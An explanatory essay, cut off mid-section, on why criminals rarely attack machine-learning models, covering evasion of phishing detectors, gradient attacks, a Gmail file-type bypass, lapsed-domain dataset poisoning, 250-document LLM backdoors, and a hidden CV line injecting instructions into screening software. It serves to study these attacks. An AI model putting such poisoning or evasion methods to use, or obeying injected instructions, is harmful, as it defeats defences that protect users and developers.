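# Why criminals seldom attack AI models directly, and what would change their incentives

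## What an attack on a model is, and when it pays

Machine learning is a way of making software that learns to make decisions from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Mail services use it to filter spam, banks use it to pick out suspicious payments, and chatbots run on it. Such software has weaknesses that ordinary programs lack, and researchers have studied them since the early 2000s. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues put the number of papers on the subject in the thousands, and argued that real attackers get by with simple tactics and make little use of the methods in those papers. Several of these researchers worked for security companies, which usually gain from alarm, so their unalarming finding deserves some extra weight.

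The most likely reason for the gap is economic. An attack can work both in the laboratory and outside it and still earn a criminal less than the crimes they already know how to commit.

### The parts of a system, and the ways to attack it

Training data are the examples from which the software learns. A learning algorithm uses them to produce a model, which takes a new input (an email, a photograph, a question) and returns an output (spam or not spam, a name, an answer). A language model is a model that reads and writes text. Most users reach a model only through a query interface, which may be a web page, an app, or a channel through which other programs send it requests. An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through tools, accounts or payments, such as an assistant that reads its owner's mail and books flights on her card. These systems also contain a good deal of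 ordinary software, and Apruzzese and colleagues stress that the model is only one component among many. A simpler filter may handle some inputs before they reach the model.

A model-level attack exploits what a model has learned or how it responds. Evasion, the kind researchers have studied most, means changing an input so that a model misclassifies it. Spammers try this when they replace the letter O with a zero, because the filter may miss the word but a human reader still recognises it.

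Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model later behaves. For example, a restaurant owner poisons a recommendation service's data if he posts hundreds of fake reviews of his own restaurant, knowing that the service learns from such reviews.

Model extraction means reproducing a model, or part of it, from its answers to queries. Someone could submit thousands of invented applications to a lender's online scoring page, record each score, and work out a close copy of the scoring rule. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, as when a start-up runs a million sentences through a paid translation service and trains its own translator on the results. Companies legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but distillation done at scale and without permission is a form of extraction.

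In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer private features of the people in its training data. Suppose a face-recognition lock reports a score for how closely a picture matches a given employee. An attacker can keep adjusting a picture until the score stops rising, and may end up with a rough likeness of someone he has never seen.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. A job applicant might add a line to her CV in white text on a white background, telling any screening software to rank her first.

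Conventional attacks, by contrast, target software, accounts or people, and would work the same if no model were present. In phishing, for example, a fake message or web page tricks someone into handing over a password. The distinction depends on how the attack works, not on what is stolen, so a thief who guesses an employee's password and downloads the file containing a company's model has carried out a conventional attack.

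Attackers can often get the same result by attacking a model directly or by breaking into the computer that runs it. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes a 3D-printed turtle that a recognition system labelled as a gun from every angle. An intruder with access to the computer could cause the same error by swapping the labels "gun" and "turtle". Schneier thought that a model that can be stolen through careful queries is even easier to steal by breaking into the machine that stores it. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, and he offered no measurements to support it. He also said breaking in might not always be the better method, because querying a model uses it as its owner intended, which is much safer than breaking into a network and may scale better than hacking computers one at a time.

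### Who does the attacking

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, divides attacks by whether the attacker wants money. An intruder who wants attention only needs to get in and take a few screenshots, while one who wants money still has most of the work to do after getting in. Herley cites a journalist whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping his devices. They caused him a great deal of trouble, but anyone who tried to turn those accounts into cash would probably have been disappointed.

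Competitors, states, activists and researchers all have reasons to attack models other than to sell what they get. A competitor can use a copied model. A state may want private data for intelligence work, and an activist may want to embarrass the company that runs the model. A researcher wants a result to publish, and one success under favourable conditions can be enough. A report that somebody has extracted a model or poisoned a dataset is therefore weak evidence about crime for profit. The calculation below applies only to people who must end up with money they can keep.

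### The calculation

For such a person, the expected profit from an attack is

profit = N(p·c·V − m) − F − L

N is the number of attempts, and p is the chance that any one of them succeeds. V is the value taken in a success, and c is the share of that value left after cash-out, which means converting the proceeds into money the attacker can keep. Each attempt costs m. F is the fixed cost of tools, servers and weeks of learning, which the attacker incurs once regardless of the number of attempts. L is the expected penalty, roughly the chance of punishment multiplied by the offender's loss if punished. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to include such costs in their assumptions about attackers.

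An attacker chooses an attack only if its profit exceeds that of his best alternative, which is the most profit he could make from other crimes with the same time and money. The invented figures below show how an attack can be profitable and still be less profitable than the alternative.

| | Stolen logins | One attack on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance of success (p) | 2% | 10% |
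| Value taken (V) | $200 | $10,000 |
| Share surviving cash-out (c) | 50% | 100% at best |
| Cost per attempt (m) | $0.50 | included in F |
| Fixed cost (F) | $500 | $60 |
| Expected profit, with L set aside | $1,000 | $940 at best |

Each stolen login brings in an average of $2 (2% of 50% of $200) and costs 50 cents to try, leaving $1.50. A thousand logins leave $1,500, or $1,000 after the $500 fixed cost.

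The attack on the model looks far more attractive at first because it costs $60 and could bring in $10,000. With a one in ten chance of success, the prize is worth $1,000 on average, so the expected profit is $940 if the attacker can cash out the full amount. If the attacker can cash out only half, as with the stolen logins, the expected profit is $440. If nobody buys the result, the attacker loses the $60.

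The comparison assumes that the two crimes take about the same time and that the attacker has the $1,000 needed for the login scheme ($500 in fixed costs and $500 in attempts). Someone with only $60 to spend cannot run that scheme and might well prefer to attack the model, provided he had a buyer. The comparison also assumes a single attack on the model. If the same $60 of preparation served for ten similar targets, with no further cost per attempt, the expected profit at a 50% cash-out rate would be $4,940, nearly five times the profit from the logins.

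Stolen logins have a thin margin, and the whole profit disappears if p falls to 1% or c to 25%. The value of c can be very low because, as Herley explains, banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need money mules, people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before they start to bounce. The supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does, and Herley thinks this is why stolen credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. The table's 50% for c assumes that the criminal already has enough mules. If c were even a full penny on the dollar, the login scheme would lose $960.

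The chance of success also depends on picking the right victims. Suppose that one target in 100,000 is worth attacking, and that the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover his costs. Herley calculates that the attacker must then find a visible sign that is 5,000 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. For comparison, mammograms achieve a ratio of about 14.5 after decades of refinement.

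Criminals can avoid the sorting problem by attacking everybody, but only with an attack that Herley calls scalable, meaning that doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Mass phishing is scalable, but most types of attack are not, because they need research or labour for each target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, explains that targeted attackers reach fewer people and so need victims of above-average value, and that this value must be visible from outside and concentrated among a few victims. An attack tailored to one company's model has to meet the same conditions.

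### Crime as a choice

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) builds his account of crime on the assumption that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by using his time and other resources elsewhere. On this view, people who become criminals differ from others in their costs and benefits, and need not have unusual motives. Becker mainly wanted to work out how much a society should spend on catching and punishing offenders, so his model treats the probability of conviction and the severity of the sentence separately. He noted a common opinion among people with judicial experience that a change in the probability affects the number of offences more than a change in the punishment does.

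Becker counts honest work among a criminal's alternatives, but the definition of the best alternative above leaves it out. This omission probably makes attacks on models look more attractive than they are, because employers pay for many of the skills needed to extract or poison a model. The effect of leaving out L is less certain. If querying a model is safer than breaking into a network, some attacks on models carry a lower expected penalty than the conventional attacks they compete with, and including L would make those attacks on models look more attractive.

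### Attacks that work and do not pay

In a survey by the security company Webroot, 20% of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20% of users come to harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) starts from this fact, which cannot be explained by the common security maxim that a system is only as strong as its weakest link.

Their explanation depends on the difference between attacking one person and attacking many. An attacker with one target can look for her weakest point and exploit it, but an attacker with millions of targets cannot tell in advance who has been careless. He pays for every attempt and makes money only from the few that succeed. Careless people escape because most other people are careful enough to make the whole campaign unprofitable.

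They worked through the case of a bank customer who has $100 in her account and uses her dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1% of customers choose such a password, that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account in a million. A method this easy would also attract competitors. If 100 attackers try it, they all get into the same accounts and split the money, so each can expect about one dollar for every million customers tried. The percentages are made up, but multiplying several small fractions gives a tiny one whatever their exact size.

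Low success rates, low average value and collisions between attackers all appear in that example. Florêncio and Herley add fraud detection, which stops the money after a successful break-in, and competition from better attacks. To illustrate that competition, they cite a method researchers had found to make a card terminal accept a stolen chip card without the right PIN. European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked that protection and were worth as much to a thief, so criminals had no reason to bypass the PIN. Criminals likewise have little reason to attack models while an easier route leads to the same money.

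Florêncio and Herley consider only attackers who want money and have no particular victim in mind. They explicitly exclude attacks motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as the patient, well-funded intrusions associated with states. They also treat the risk of arrest as negligible.

### The work-averse attacker

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) examines when criminals who already have methods that pay invest in new ones, in the case of ordinary software flaws. An exploit is a piece of code or a technique that takes advantage of such a flaw. Building one is expensive at the start, while keeping an old one in use costs little. Income from the old exploit declines slowly as users install fixes, and a new exploit adds income only from machines that the old one can no longer reach. The attacker therefore does best to wait a long time before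 introducing a new exploit. The wait is longer when the new exploit costs more to build, and shorter when it opens up many more machines. Under ordinary assumptions about how people discount future income, the paper estimates a minimum wait of between 100 and 400 days.

They tested the model on records that the security company Symantec collected from more than a million computers, covering up to three years for each. Attackers mostly used one exploit per version of a program and favoured flaws that were simple to exploit. In about 20% of cases, attacks 1,000 days apart still relied on the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, gave an exploit's typical life as two years. The one clear exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two exploits against the same version. One exploit was the other with its code rearranged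 and its variable names changed, so making the additional exploit had taken almost no effort.

The researchers extracted the data in 2013, all of it came from one company's customers, and their statistical model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. The data cover mass attackers and leave out specialist groups that pursue a few valuable targets. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that other causes could produce the same pattern. Very few people may have the skill to write exploits, though the lively underground trade in them suggests otherwise, or the parts of an attack may be hard to find and buy.

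None of the records concern machine learning, so applying the result to models is an inference, though a fairly natural one. To a criminal who makes a living from phishing, poisoning a dataset is a new exploit with a high and uncertain fixed cost, so he will probably put it off while phishing still pays. The Internet Explorer case suggests that attackers add a new method sooner once somebody else has done the hard part and shared code or automation makes copying it nearly free.

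### Criminals who do not calculate

This account can seem to credit offenders with more foresight than they have. Many know little about their chances of success or arrest, and repeat what worked last time. Expected utility theory, on which Becker relied, routinely fails to predict how people choose under risk. Outsiders also know little about how attackers decide. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to find out, and wrote in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* that the factors behind attackers' economic decisions remained unclear and unquantified.

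Much of the argument still holds, because it requires very little calculation by any individual. Florêncio and Herley describe attackers repeating and copying attacks that make a profit, and abandoning those that lose money. Imitation and running out of cash are enough to produce this pattern. Habit also delays new methods, much as work aversion does, and we cannot tell from the Symantec records whether a criminal worked out that a new exploit should wait or never thought about it.

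The objection is stronger against claims about attacks that hardly anyone has tried. Trial and error can weed out only what people have attempted, and Herley points out that an attacker has to find victims before he can learn how to find them. An attack on models may therefore be rare because it does not pay, or only because too few criminals have tested it. If ignorance is the obstacle, one well-publicised success could bring many imitators within weeks, but publicity will change very little if nobody will buy what the attack yields.

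## Phishing pages that evade machine-learning detectors

Phishing is one area where criminals do attack models for money. Security companies use machine learning to detect and block fake login pages. A page makes money only while it stays off the blocklists, so its operator has a direct financial reason to evade the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues examined one security company's records of such pages, and their study is probably the closest published look at how criminals attacked a model in commercial use.

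### What the phishers did

The detector combined several image classifiers for tasks such as identifying logos, comparing a page's appearance with that of genuine sites, and finding login forms. Together they produced a score for how likely a page was to be phishing. The system automatically blocked or allowed pages based on this score and sent those with inconclusive scores to human analysts.

In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those imitating the 40 most popular targets, it marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of the uncertain pages, looking for any that somebody might have altered to mislead the model. They stopped when they had found 100 possible attacks, about 2% of the roughly 4,600 screenshots they had reviewed. The other pages were hard to classify for innocent reasons, for example because the imitated company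 had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background pictures.

| Trick | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Altered styling of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Company name left out | 16 |
| Logo left out | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
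| Masking part of the image | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tricks. Most of the common tricks interfere with optical character recognition, the software that reads text in images. If the company's name is part of a blurred or stretched logo, the software may misread it, while a person in a hurry still recognises the brand. Phishers have used such methods for decades.

All of this is evasion, and therefore a model-level attack, but the researchers found no sign of the mathematical methods that dominate the research literature.

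The sample contains only pages that the detector scored as uncertain, so a page that fooled it completely would have been confidently scored as safe and never reached the analysts. Some of the blurred logos may also be the result of careless copying rather than deliberate evasion. And an uncertain score is only a partial success for the phisher, since an analyst could still block the page. The study therefore shows that simple tricks can make a commercial detector uncertain, but it doesn't measure how often they got a page through or how much the page then earned.

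### How a gradient attack works

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the model's input. Each slope gives the rate at which the model's error changes as that number changes. An attacker who knows the slopes knows which way to nudge every pixel. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a draft paper about software that detects network intrusions, describe a simple and widely used version, the fast gradient sign method:

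x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and J measures the model's error. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, is the slope of the error with respect to each number in the input. The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and moves each number by a small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. More elaborate versions take many smaller steps and recalculate the slopes after each one.

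Changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large change in a detector's score. Suppose a picture of a phishing page has 10,000 pixels and a phishing score of 0.9, and the best tiny change to any one pixel lowers the score by 0.00005. If the effects add up, changing all 10,000 pixels lowers the score to 0.4. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

The attacker needs the parameters θ to calculate the slopes directly, and companies often keep them private. He could instead estimate the slopes by submitting many slightly different pages and recording how the score changes, or he could train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the altered page also fools the real one. The phishing detector gave outsiders very little information. To find out whether a page had passed, a phisher would have had to subscribe to the security product, open his own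 page, and wait to see whether the company added it to its blocklist.

A phisher can try to evade detection by blurring a logo, without knowing which detector he is up against. Researchers usually try to keep their changes to an image too small for people to notice, but a phisher can accept visible damage as long as enough victims still type in their passwords.

The gradient method therefore has to earn enough extra money to cover its fixed cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that blurring logos gets 30% of a phisher's pages past a detector, a gradient method gets 60% past, and each page that gets past earns $20. The gradient method then earns an extra $6 per page on average. If it costs $6,000 to develop, he needs 1,000 pages to break even. If the security company learns to recognise his pages after 300, he ends up $4,200 worse off than if he had kept blurring logos.

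The result changes when a single error by the model releases a large sum. If the model checked faces before approving a $50,000 payment, the same increase in the success rate, from 30% to 60%, would be worth an average of $15,000 on the first attempt, provided the thief could keep the money.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He said that calculating the altered input took little effort compared with building a tool to produce many varied attacks that shared no recognisable trace. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them at scale. Sophos sells this kind of protection, and Berlin offered no test of the claim. The researcher Battista Biggio replied that his field wanted to show that some designs were much less secure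 than others, and had never set out to beat a complete commercial product.

### The layers around the model

Even a perfect attack on a classifier may achieve little if other defences surround it. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner Meta, draw on the company's experience to describe Facebook's four-layer system against spam.

The automation layer is designed to block bots and scripts. It also blocks anyone who sends many test inputs in a short time, as an outsider would to estimate a gradient. The access layer checks whether an account obtained its posting permission legitimately, because most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts. The activity layer monitors behaviour, such as how fast an account posts and whom it contacts. Only the application layer classifies the content itself, using the kind of deep-learning model that researchers usually attack.

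The activity layer works largely because each spam post earns very little. Very few people who see an advertisement for fake Ray-Bans buy a pair, so a spammer has to publish a huge number of posts, which ordinary users don't do. A spammer could post slowly to imitate a normal person, but he would put more effort into each post without earning more from it. Few spammers try this, and Facebook can miss them without much harm.

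A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him, so he doesn't know what to fix. A separate component chooses the response, which may be a ban, a removed post, a puzzle to prove he is human, or no immediate action. The same post may get different responses at different times.

If each of the four layers independently let through 20% of a spammer's posts, 16 posts in 10,000 would survive. If the spammer could fool the content classifier every time, 80 would survive, and the other three layers would still stop more than 99% of his posts. These figures are only illustrative, because Facebook's layers share information and the case study gives no catch rate for any of them.

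### Why query counts understate the work

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs. A 2021 contest showed that this can be misleading. Entrants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite their code so that each page looked the same on screen but fooled seven detectors. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, and anything below 0.1 counted as a success. Four teams got the full 70 points, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they used.

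| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | day 31 | day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | day 31 | day 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | day 5 | day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 |

The winning attack used about half as many queries as the one in third place, but it appears to have taken far more working time. Two people over 42 days could have worked at most 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the lone competitor in third place. These are upper limits because nobody recorded their hours. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, described their approach as "wait-and-see" and may have been idle for much of the contest. They also knew from day 12 that somebody had achieved a perfect score with 608 queries, which gave them a target to beat.

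The scoring rules penalized queries but not time spent. The winners said they first considered copying the detectors, but gave up the idea because it would have taken too many queries. The fourth-place team probably automated its 9,982 queries and may have done the least work of the four. A criminal with unlimited access to a detector might well automate his queries too, but the automation layer in a system like Facebook's would hinder him.

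Knowledge of malware can also help attackers more than mathematics does. In a similar contest in 2020, entrants had to get 50 malicious programs past a set of malware detectors. The winners used a well-known trick, hiding each program inside another, and beat every detector. These included the winner of the contest's defensive half, which stopped 77% of all the malware that attackers submitted.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that security assessments should start from costs, including people's time. A designer first compares what an attacker would gain with what the attack would cost, to estimate roughly how likely the attack is. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would do to get the risk, and decides whether a defence is worth its cost. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and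 found that 27% never mentioned cost. Those that did often left out human effort. They suggest estimating how long the attack code took to write as one remedy, though an imperfect one.

By this reasoning, a company can sensibly leave a model open to an attack that researchers have shown to work, if a criminal would gain little from it or a simple rule elsewhere would stop it. But the company making that decision may not be the one that loses money if the attack succeeds. In the authors' example, a criminal gets ransomware past a commercial detector. The customer pays the ransom, while the detector's vendor usually loses very little because its contract or insurance covers the failure.

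### How rare these attacks are

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about failures of AI systems. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched its more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, they found two results for the keyword "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

These counts are weaker evidence of rarity than they appear. Half of one company's uncertain pages from a single month contained 100 apparent cases of evasion, and hardly anyone would report a blurred logo to a database of AI failures. The search mostly shows that few reports used the researchers' terms.

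The counts make one well-known forecast look wrong. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err). Nobody can check that percentage against a list of incidents that omits ordinary cyberattacks. But if nearly a third of attacks had been of this kind, a search of 1,600 reports should have turned up more than eight.

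People who build AI systems have generally not worried about attacks on their models. Apruzzese and colleagues cite interviews at 28 companies in 2020, where most participants didn't know how to answer questions about such attacks. When another team asked hundreds of practitioners about defences in 2022, the general response was "Why do so?" They may have judged the risk correctly, or they may not have known about it.

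In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% reported that a third party could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, the access an attacker needs to calculate gradients directly. Including attacks that work without a copy of the model raised the share to 34.6%.

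The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. About 37% of the practitioners allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only two of eleven published query-based attacks succeeded with fewer than 100 queries.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents are known. This can only be part of the explanation, because a third of the systems in their sample were open to some form of evasion. They also cite earlier reports of evasion and poisoning in practice. The survey answers are self-reported, come mainly from Europe and North America, and cover AI systems of all kinds, many of which a thief would have no reason to fool.

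### Attacks that nobody notices

Perhaps criminals do use gradients and defenders fail to notice. A detector raises no alert when a page evades it, so the best attacks would be the hardest to find. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, and their paper ends with the remark that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients", though nobody can prove it yet. Even when they have an evasive page to examine, they say, it is extremely difficult to tell whether the attacker calculated the changes or made an educated guess, and the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

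Later work has not settled the matter. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale of 1 to 100, but the answers clustered around the middle and the researchers concluded that they were unusable. elShehaby and Matrawy repeat that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection, but they cite the 2022 study by Apruzzese and colleagues for this and add no new evidence. Their own argument is that intrusion detectors run inside a company's network, where outsiders can neither see the model nor send it test inputs.

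Investigators could, in principle, get better evidence by starting with people who lost money and tracing the pages that deceived them, rather than starting with pages that a detector flagged. If simple tricks are enough, most of those pages should show the same blurred and cropped logos. If gradient attacks are common but unseen, many should look flawless to a person yet have received a confident "safe" score from the detector in use at the time.

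Criminals' tools would be even more informative. Many phishers use ready-made kits, and finding code for calculating gradients in a kit that police seized or researchers bought would be close to proof that criminals use gradient-based attacks. A large collection of kits without such code would be strong evidence against widespread use, but weaker evidence about a skilled group that writes its own tools and pursues a few valuable targets.

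For mass phishing, the economic explanation seems the more likely of the two, because simple tricks were still causing trouble for a commercial detector in 2022 and most phishers had little reason to develop or buy anything better. That explanation is much weaker for a patient attacker with one rich target, who needs to succeed only once and has good reason to keep the method secret.

### A gradient attack on Gmail

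The best evidence that a gradient attack can sometimes be the easier option comes from Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, tested Gmail's defences with its permission.

Gmail checks attachments in stages because running every scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. After a quick search for known malware, it identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner. One of the tools it uses to identify file types is Magika, a neural network. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could calculate its gradients.

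The researchers changed bytes that have no effect on how a file works, such as comments inside a PDF. Magika then misidentified the file's type, and Gmail sent it to the wrong scanner. The researchers therefore didn't have to fool the right scanner, which would have been much harder. Across seven common file formats, changing at most 13 bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases. Such small changes worked partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its size.

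The 90% figure applies only to Magika, and getting malware to a victim took more work. The researchers picked a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed. They disguised it from older file-identification tools as well as Magika, and removed the ".pdf" ending because Gmail also uses file names to choose a scanner. The email arrived at a second account they controlled, and the file opened normally on one version of Linux. On other computers, an attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the ending. This shows that the attack is possible, but not how often the whole chain would succeed.

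Nasr and colleagues argue that a criminal in this position should prefer the gradient attack, because the usual way of hiding malware from a good scanner is laborious. Their argument is convincing for this system at that time, but it depends on Google's unusual decision to publish the exact model, which removed most of the up-front work of attacking it.

The researchers then tried to make the attack harder again. Retraining a private copy of Magika from a different random starting point cut the success rate from about 90% to 35% when the attacker changed ten bytes, but attackers could regain much of that success by training more substitute models. A stronger defence scrambled the input with a secret key, using one round of a standard encryption method, before the private model processed it. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time.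 The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

Even with the new defence, the model still made mistakes when the researchers changed a large number of bytes at random, an attack that requires no gradients. A criminal has no reason to change only 50 bytes, since nobody reads the hidden parts of a PDF.

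## Poisoning the data a model learns from

Someone who poisons training data must wait for other people to collect the data, train a model on it and build the model into a product, and he controls none of those steps. A phisher, by contrast, finds out within days whether a blurred logo has earned him anything. Planting poisoned data can be very cheap, so data poisoning is a good test of whether low cost is enough to attract criminals.

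### Part of a dataset for $60

Many large collections of training images are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants the images downloads them from the original sites. Some of those sites close, and their domain names go back on sale. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that whoever buys such a domain can serve any image they choose to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

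At July 2023 prices, someone could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public datasets of roughly 400 million and 750 million captioned images, by spending $60 a year on lapsed domains. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Researchers bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, but did not serve any altered images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

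To test the effect of poisoning, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, all from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. They then trained an image-recognition model on the altered copy. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image in 60% of attempts. In a second test, it made a filter for indecent pictures flag a chosen image in more than 90% of attempts.

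For text, Carlini and colleagues described a method that requires no purchase. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a predictable schedule, and many developers train models on those copies. A vandal can change an article minutes before the copying program reaches it, so the copy includes the change even if a moderator soon reverts it.

The image attack had been possible for years, so the researchers looked for anyone who had used it. They searched for sites that had changed hands and whose pictures had changed since each dataset came out. In CC3M, an older dataset, they found one match, whose new owner was a domain squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found no match in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of its four million sites with altered pictures.

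A careful attacker could have escaped this search. But the squatter had bought what a poisoner needs and used it to show advertisements, which earn money immediately. Carlini and colleagues list other criminal uses of lapsed domains, such as impersonating defunct banks, taking over old email addresses, and spreading malware through code that other websites still load. These are all conventional attacks that a poisoner could launch with the same purchase.

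The attack has also become harder for some datasets. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added a check that compares each downloaded picture with a digital fingerprint of the original. But three datasets published after the researchers' warning had no such check.

### What 250 documents can do

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to plant one, which for a large model would mean an enormous amount of text. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

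The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

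The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish output is harmless, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without any further training. Before releasing a model, developers train it further on examples of helpful and safe answers, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive this. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, extra training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

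Later work cautions against applying the number 250 too broadly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than today's leading models, and that teaching a model to produce gibberish is far simpler than teaching it to steal data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that a model's sensitivity to poison changed as its training progressed. The experiment therefore suggests that the necessary number can be small, but an attacker could not rely on 250 being enough.

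### Getting into the training data

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, but an outsider has to get theirs collected first, and most web text never reaches a model. The developers of Olmo 3, a language model with openly published methods, began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, repetitive pages and near-identical copies, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). If an attacker posted the same page 250 times, such filtering would probably remove nearly all the copies.

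In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated an attacker's odds of poisoning training data by leaving comments on other people's websites. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in training datasets, then ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3.

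| Stage | Share of remaining pages that pass |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| Page passes rules against spam and repetition | 28.8% |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section, and a program can easily skip the rest. Posting 6,300 comments is a modest job for a spammer with automated tools. The attacker would probably need to post more than that, since the researchers did not post on live sites and could not see which ones would have blocked a bot. They also found that buying advertisements would not work, because the version of a page that Common Crawl saves does not include the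 text of advertisements.

Opponents of AI have already got some material into training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that website owners use against crawlers, the programs that collect pages for archives and AI companies. One of them, Poison Fountain, feeds crawlers text and code containing deliberate mistakes. The other two trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl, a public web archive, had stored 564 documents from addresses running such tools, and one page from a maze had reached FineWeb, a published training dataset.

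When Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through a standard set of filters, 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. About two-thirds of the code samples they checked by hand contained errors. The filters test whether a document looks like good code or prose, but cannot check whether it is correct.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used in the best-known poisoning experiment, but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims that one brand was better than another. Plausible lies are therefore more likely than gibberish to survive rewriting, and it is easier to imagine somebody paying to plant them.

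### Selling a recommendation

A company might pay to have chatbots recommend its products. Graf and colleagues tested this by training models on short exchanges that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often the models assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

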